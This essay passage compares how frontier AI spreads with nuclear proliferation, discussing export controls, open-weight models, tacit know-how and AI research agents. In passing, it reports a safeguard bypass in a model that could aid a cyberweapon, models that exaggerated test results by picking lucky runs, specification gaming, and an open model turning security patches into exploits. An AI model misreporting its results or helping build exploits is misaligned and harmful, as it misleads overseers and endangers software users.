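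American law offers few ways to stop this. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Sharma adds that a ban on downloading them may be unlawful, and that Congress has so far restricted only what the government itself buys and uses. After the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions.

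China could do more to slow its own companies' releases, and is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of their most advanced models, though these would affect only future models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run a large model at scale are an obvious candidate.

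### What outsiders can see

A cluster of thousands of chips needs a large building, cooling and a lot of power, so a government would find it hard to hide a frontier training run completely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's form of deterrence depends on this visibility, because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. They want governments to be more open about their data centres, and to put them far from cities in case somebody attacks one.

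But outsiders who can see a data centre cannot tell whether its chips are training a frontier model, serving a shopping website or simulating the weather. They have a similar problem with Iran's tunnels, but inspectors who get into an enrichment plant can measure the uranium. Inspectors in a data centre would need its records, or chips with built-in monitoring of their workloads.

The location of a data centre may also not show who is using its computing power. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, gives Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. A government could not get enriched uranium through remote access to another country's centrifuges, because the material would still have to be physically delivered.

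AI also has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials still doubted the evidence, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. The article predicts a much vaguer threshold for superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field), if anyone builds it, and expects governments to be slow to agree that it has happened. An AI system's capabilities are easy to detect if its developer publishes the results, but there may be few signs of them if the developer keeps its best model secret.

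### Chip controls in 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group brought together the main exporters of nuclear technology. Controls on AI chips depend more on one government, the United States, which has repeatedly changed its policy on them.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to figures that a congressional committee released in November (Associated Press report in ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

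Nvidia told reporters that it had made only limited shipments of the approved chips and then stopped. If all of them were delivered, they would be enough for about 300 clusters of the size in the training example. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

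On 16 November the department tightened its controls instead. A new rule is meant to stop companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centres (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sellers and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. Investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

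Export controls on AI chips, like those on nuclear technology, tend to block the methods that earlier buyers used. The United States restricted chip sales to China for years before it restricted remote use of the same chips. The large approvals of chip sales to China also resemble the exemption that the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India in 2008, when other interests outweighed nonproliferation.

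Analysts disagree about how much the controls achieve. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that favours strict controls, argues that they delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models and give the United States time to spread its own. An article in Just Security agrees that controls can buy time but thinks they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight models let people worldwide build on each other's work. Writers at Lawfare call the idea that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead a fallacy.

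These views are compatible if controls can only cause delay, but delay is less useful for AI than it was for the bomb. A country whose nuclear programme took ten years longer might abandon it in the meantime, as Argentina and Brazil did. AI developers are unlikely to lose interest while they wait for chips. Delay is therefore useful mainly if somebody uses the extra time, for example to fix software flaws before more people have models that can exploit them.

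### The order to withdraw two models

The United States has also tried to control access to models directly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

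The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides wanted to settle the dispute quickly.

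It is unclear what the government can legally control in such a case. Weights are the easiest thing to treat as an export, since they are technology that someone can carry abroad. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. The government might argue that particular answers from a model, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled information. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this justifies blocking access in advance, since the answers do not yet exist. A Biden administration rule would have explicitly controlled some weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

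Developers also faced pressure beyond export controls. The executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review of advanced models, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as stopping short of formal licensing. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It also objects to the secrecy of the rules, which the government reportedly finished in August. The rules were still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which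 models they covered.

The ability to cut off access to models that companies keep on their own servers is a stronger form of control than any nuclear supplier had. Canada could not switch off the research reactor it had supplied when India used the reactor's plutonium for a bomb, whereas the American government made two models unavailable everywhere in one evening. Six weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which no government could withdraw. Strict control of hosted models may therefore push some users towards models whose weights are public, which no one can control.

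### Who wants it

Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, 21 never built the bomb, and many of them decided they were better off without it. The bomb was expensive, produced no revenue and could make its owner a target.

Few of the factors that slowed nuclear spread apply to frontier AI. A company can sell access to a model and use the money to train the next one. Governments want AI for hospitals, schools, tax offices and armies, so they can buy it without having to justify acquiring a weapon of mass destruction. Klyman and Piliero cite figures showing that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons meant influencing a few dozen governments, but limiting the spread of AI also means influencing many companies whose investors expect a return.

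The difference in demand can matter more than a difference in difficulty. If eight countries can build something and each has a one-in-four chance of deciding to, the expected number that build it is two. If each has a nine-in-ten chance, the expected number is about seven. A barrier that stopped half of those who tried would still leave three or four, more than in the first case with no barrier.

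Demand for AI also has no obvious limit. A government may need only a few bombs to deter an enemy, and can then stop building them. AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI depends on how well it performs, so a country or company with last year's model still has a reason to want this year's. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception, if whoever built it first gained a lasting advantage. That would make AI's strategic value more like the bomb's, but would hardly reduce the number of governments that wanted it.

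However, a country can want to use AI without wanting to build a frontier model. Most countries that want nuclear electricity don't build their own enrichment plants, and most countries that want AI will probably buy access or download a model. Sharma finds that governments in developing countries choose Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheap and offer more control than a foreign company's service. Those governments have little reason to spend billions of dollars training a rival model. Easy access may therefore keep the number of frontier developers small while spreading AI's abilities widely.

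That is encouraging for anyone worried mainly about an arms race between developers. But it does little to prevent misuse by terrorists, who would need only a sufficiently capable model that someone else had built. Governments' weak demand for the bomb is not reassuring about terrorists either, because governments risked having their cities destroyed.

Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear energy has a clear boundary between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system might help design a drug or a nerve agent. They exaggerate the nuclear boundary, since the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. But most power stations use uranium enriched far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the enrichment level, while no comparable measurement exists for AI models.

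### Reliable access as a guarantee

Security guarantees reduced allies' demand for nuclear weapons by giving them some of the protection the bomb would have provided. The closest equivalent in AI is a promise of dependable access to another country's models and chips. A government that trusts the promise has less reason to pay for its own.

The United States has a programme to export AI to its partners, with faster licence reviews and access to federal credit. The order to Anthropic made the offer less convincing because it cut off friendly and hostile countries alike. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the signal to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that these customers would now have "a harder time committing to purchasing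 US-made AI".

South Korea began to seek the bomb after the United States unexpectedly withdrew a division. Countries that lose trust in American AI have an easier alternative, since they can download an open model within hours. Some had started to hedge before June. According to Sharma, developers of the leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. But a downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones, so these countries still depend on whoever publishes the next release. If China also restricts its model weights, more governments might decide to train their own models.

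A guarantee of access to an AI model also lacks most of what made nuclear guarantees work. American troops were in West Germany to defend it against attack, and the threat of withdrawing them was serious. Access to a model doesn't protect a country from invasion, though losing that access could hurt an economy that had come to rely on it.

### A treaty and a norm

No treaty limits who may have frontier AI, and no international inspectors check who has it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. But AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which could reward members with civilian technology because they could not easily get it elsewhere. The regime also rested on an unusual consensus about the danger after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

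The first objection is weaker for chips than for models. Inspectors could count chips, and the countries that make the best ones could offer them to governments that accept inspections. An agreement about large training runs might need only a few members at first, because the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the relevant computing power, according to a 2024 estimate by Klyman and Piliero. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation while they were enemies, but they were restraining other countries and kept their own arsenals. An agreement to limit American and Chinese training runs would be closer to arms control between the two countries, which is usually harder.

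Existing international declarations on AI commit countries to much less. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers have an especially strong responsibility for safety. But the declaration is not binding and sets no limits on what anyone may build.

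A norm against possessing AI looks even less likely. Sweden gained standing by giving up the bomb, but governments now gain it by announcing their own AI. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, using a DeepSeek model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. That pressure concerned the Chinese technology, and nobody objected to Malaysia having AI.

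Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend norms about what countries and companies do with AI. They suggest, for example, that the United States and China agree to limit its use in influence operations, and that developers assess a system's risks before releasing it. Their precedents include a 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships without limiting either navy, and a 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. Within a few years, American officials accused China of breaking that promise. A ship's captain can see when another ship comes too close, but proving who broke into a computer is much harder, and misuse of AI will often be just as hard to trace.

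## How far does tacit know-how slow the spread of frontier AI?

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets a finished model. A company that wants to build its own frontier model still has to train it, and some of the knowledge this takes may be unwritten and held only by people who have done it. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for tacit knowledge about the bomb in the history of the first laboratory, in what designers told them, and in how long later countries took to build their own. All three kinds of evidence exist for AI, though practitioners' statements are harder to trust because most practitioners work for competing companies.

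### Training a large model from published methods

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper gave the model's dimensions and main training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights. Two years later Meta released a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and published the team's logbook with it.

Meta's paper on OPT describes two months of training on 992 chips, with at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. Sometimes the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, shot up. The team then returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. They also tried a different procedure for adjusting the weights, but dropped it when progress stalled.

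Google had similar trouble with a larger model, PaLM, which it described in 2022. The loss spiked about twenty times at irregular intervals. Each time, the engineers restarted training from shortly before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The data didn't seem to be at fault, because the same batches caused no trouble when training resumed from a different saved copy of the model. Google's engineers had a remedy without a full explanation, much like the weapons designers whose codes gave the right answer for unknown reasons. But the remedy can be described in a sentence, and anyone could use it once Google had published it.

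By 2024 Meta had written software to do much of this work, which had kept engineers up at night, just as the DNA-copying machine had automated an earlier skill. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but only three needed significant manual work. Per chip per day, that is less than a hundredth of the rate of manual restarts for OPT, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same thing.

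Published methods still leave a lot out. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it, so anyone repeating the work has to reconstruct the missing details. In *PaperBench*, a 2025 test from OpenAI, AI agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best one scored 21 percent. People with doctoral training in the field scored 41 percent on three of the papers after 48 hours of work. More time would probably have helped them, but even experts could not simply follow the published methods.

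Many teams have learned to train large models anyway, though few can train one of the best. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten new designs from January and February 2026. One was a model with 400 billion weights from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not been following. The Indian company Sarvam released two large models in March.

### Judgment and the people who have it

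AI developers can now calculate some things that might otherwise have required judgment. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power. Weapons designers, by contrast, were pleased with a prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield. But loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers still have to decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run.

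Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was the know-how its staff had built up. DeepSeek gives its weights away, so this view suited its interests. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models for years, is less sure that closed laboratories know much that others don't. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he is surprised that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. He thinks they may do so where their developers can train directly on feedback from users. That advantage would come from data, so a rival could not get it by hiring a few experts.

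AI researchers can take what they know to a competitor much more easily than weapons designers could. California, where many of the companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and released a competing model two years later. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and released a small first model that September. Researchers also move from open projects to closed ones. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* describes how Dubois helped create Alpaca, the small Stanford model trained on an OpenAI model's answers, and then went to OpenAI, where his team helped build GPT-5.5.

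Companies pay a great deal for such people. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta presumably thought they knew or could do something valuable, but we can't tell from the size of an offer whether a company is paying for judgment, an employer's secrets or unusual talent.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a follower can succeed without experienced foreign staff. Liang said nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. This fits Carrigan's finding that successful bomb programmes relied on their own citizens. However, some of DeepSeek's other researchers had spent time in the United States, so personal contact may have helped.

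### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models give a rough idea of how long followers need to catch up, because outsiders can test them on the day they appear. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

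The next table compares such lags with those of the bomb, measured in days from the first American test to each follower's first test. The AI lags are Raschka's figures for the day the weights came out.

| Follower | Days behind |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | 1,505 |
| United Kingdom, 1952 | 2,636 |
| France, 1960 | 5,325 |
| China, 1964 | 7,032 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 130 |
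| Kimi K3, 2026 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo, 2026 | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | 64 |

The shortest lag for the bomb was more than eight times as long as the longest lag for AI. But these lags are measured from the leader's success, and France and China started their programmes about ten years after the first American test. Every later programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi could date took 1.3 to 3.7 times as long as the American one, when each is measured from its own start.

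DeepSeek allows a similar calculation. The company began in July 2023 and released R1 in January 2025, 18 months later. The OpenAI model that R1 matched was presumably o1-preview, released 130 days earlier, when OpenAI was eight years and nine months old. DeepSeek therefore took about a sixth of the time. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's speed, because the company started with chips and engineers from its founder's hedge fund, while OpenAI had spent much of its early life on robots and video games. But even if OpenAI's effort is counted from its first GPT model in June 2018, DeepSeek took only a quarter of the time.

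Followers have therefore been faster than the leader in AI, though they were slower with the bomb. One likely reason is that AI research has been more open. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, while the Manhattan Project's scientists published very little about how to make a weapon.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier varies a lot with the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Their average shortfall on its index about equalled the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts two recent open models four to seven months behind in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.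 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months in October.

The same open model can make the lag behind the frontier look short or long. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only when Llama 3.1 405B appeared in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the frontier. Both can be right because Llama scored well above GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 86 against 75.7.

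Extrapolating from these lags is risky, as it was from lists of countries able to build the bomb. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based the date in its title on how long open models had been taking to catch up. On that day, Raschka found the best open model still 93 days behind.

### What a three-month lag hides

Developers can match a rival model's benchmark scores more easily than its abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Lambert also finds closed models more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

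The same caution applies to the leaders. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models real tasks from their own workplace, and the two best models scored 65 percent. They point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. If followers are weakest at tasks that are hard to grade, the published lags are too short.

Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If Anthropic had tested a model internally for two months before releasing it, a public lag of three months would be an actual lag of five months.

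Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, can also shorten the lag, but a company that catches up this way may not learn how the better model was made and may struggle to go any further. The importance of distillation is disputed. She Zongming (2026), in the Chinese article *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro counts against the charge that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, because Moonshot released the model after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. Moonshot credits its own architecture for K3's performance.

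Many followers were also working independently. If two companies each need a year to develop a model and one starts three months after the other, it will finish three months behind even if neither learns from the other. Similarly, two European laboratories built an advanced TEA laser within six months of the Canadians, apparently by themselves. A short lag may therefore mean that several teams already had the know-how, rather than that it spread quickly from one to the others.

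Other causes make the lag longer than missing know-how alone would. Chinese developers have fewer of the best chips, and Amazon may have started later or spent less. Because some influences lengthen the lag and others shorten it, its length doesn't directly measure the effect of tacit knowledge.

### Secrets and skills

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effect of know-how from that of computing power. They used a statistical model to estimate how the scores of 809 language models on one benchmark depended on computing power, release date and developer. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Over the period they studied, the computing power behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold, while advances shared across the field had the same effect as about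 a 7.5-fold increase in computing power.

Developers differed in efficiency, especially with smaller models. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, which requires access to those models as well as skill. Mertens and colleagues count datasets, "teacher" models, secret techniques and good engineering together as "secret sauce", so their figures can't show how much of it is tacit.

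Their large figure for computing power may also include the effect of some know-how. A company needs skilled engineers to keep thousands of chips working on one model, as the OPT logbook shows, but in a statistical model the engineers' contribution will be counted as part of the effect of the chips. Still, a developer that is half as efficient as a rival can often get the same result with twice the computing power, whereas a country that didn't know how to make a bomb work could not make up for it with more plutonium.

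Anthropic acknowledges that it keeps some of its knowledge secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw data on each stage of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

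Redacting a document protects only what a reader could learn from it, so if Anthropic is right about the risk, this part of its advantage is explicit knowledge that one leak could give to everybody. The redacted figures might help competitors even if they contained no techniques, because a company that knows an approach works at large scale knows where to spend its money. The note in *New Scientist* helped British laser builders in much the same way.

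Outsiders can't check whether all the redactions were necessary, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to withhold too much. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

METR's report also suggests that the documents alone would not be enough. Much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. A rival with the full report would face the same problem and know less about the experiments behind it.

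Secrets and skills spread differently, so they need different protection. Better security can keep a list of training settings inside a company, but it does little to retain the skills of an experienced researcher who resigns. Even if forbidden to reveal the settings, the researcher will still know how to recognise a promising experiment.

### Can AI agents make the skill copyable?

An AI agent's learned skills are stored in its weights. The developer can run thousands of copies, customers can rent them, and anyone who obtains the weights gets the skills too. If agents learn to do AI research well, know-how that now moves with people could spread as fast as the models.

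OpenAI's figures suggest that this has begun. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents did best at checking training runs, the sort of work that filled Meta's logbook. They failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for running models. OpenAI says that humans are still central to the work.

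Falck and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, to fill gaps in research papers. They removed figures from 100 papers and had it repeat the experiments behind them within an hour, often on a smaller scale. Faraday has 27 billion weights and relies on a much larger model, GPT-5.5, for programming. It beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73 percent of tasks similar to those it was trained on, and on 60 percent of tasks from other sciences.

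At one byte per weight, copying Faraday over the one-gigabit connection in the earlier example would take less than four minutes, whereas training a weapons designer takes five to ten years. But the copy would be less useful without access to GPT-5.5, and reproducing one figure in an hour is far easier than training a frontier model.

Epoch AI's harder test gave a less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, achieving 15 percent of the human method's gain. Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and selecting those that scored well by chance.

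Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method also fell short, as did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the original paper. Collins found much the same with the laser, where reading the paper was not enough. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The test covered only one method, though, and they don't report how well human engineers would have done with the same paper and number of chips.

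Agents are also improving quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments to an earlier record-holding solution, such as shortening the training, while Fable introduced new ideas. A test from 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in 2027.

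### A lasting barrier or only a delay

The case for a lasting barrier depends on the leaders gaining know-how as fast as it leaks. Suppose a leading company finds one improvement a month that makes training 5 percent more efficient, and each improvement takes six months to reach its followers. The followers then stay six improvements behind, so they always need about 34 percent more computing power for the same result (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

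AI research agents could widen the gap between the leader and its followers. If they double the leader's discoveries to two a month while leaks still take six months, followers will be twelve improvements behind and need about 80 percent more computing power to match the leader. The lag would still be six months, so measuring it in months would not show that the gap in ability had grown. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled makes this a real possibility, particularly if the company keeps its best agents to itself.

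The argument that know-how only causes delay is that the same agents would also help followers. If agents halve the leak time to three months, followers will again be only six improvements behind. Staff will also keep changing jobs, and teams working on the same problems will keep finding similar answers. The lags so far favour this view. By AISI's measure, the lag in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, and Lambert saw no growing gap despite the leaders' extra computing power. However, most of that period came before agents were doing much of the research.

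Which case matters more depends on what someone is worried about. A company that wants to stay ahead benefits from a gap that never closes, even if each advance reaches competitors within months. But a permanent gap offers little protection against a particular dangerous ability, because followers need to reach only a fixed level to have it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the example of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model behind the frontier that turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.
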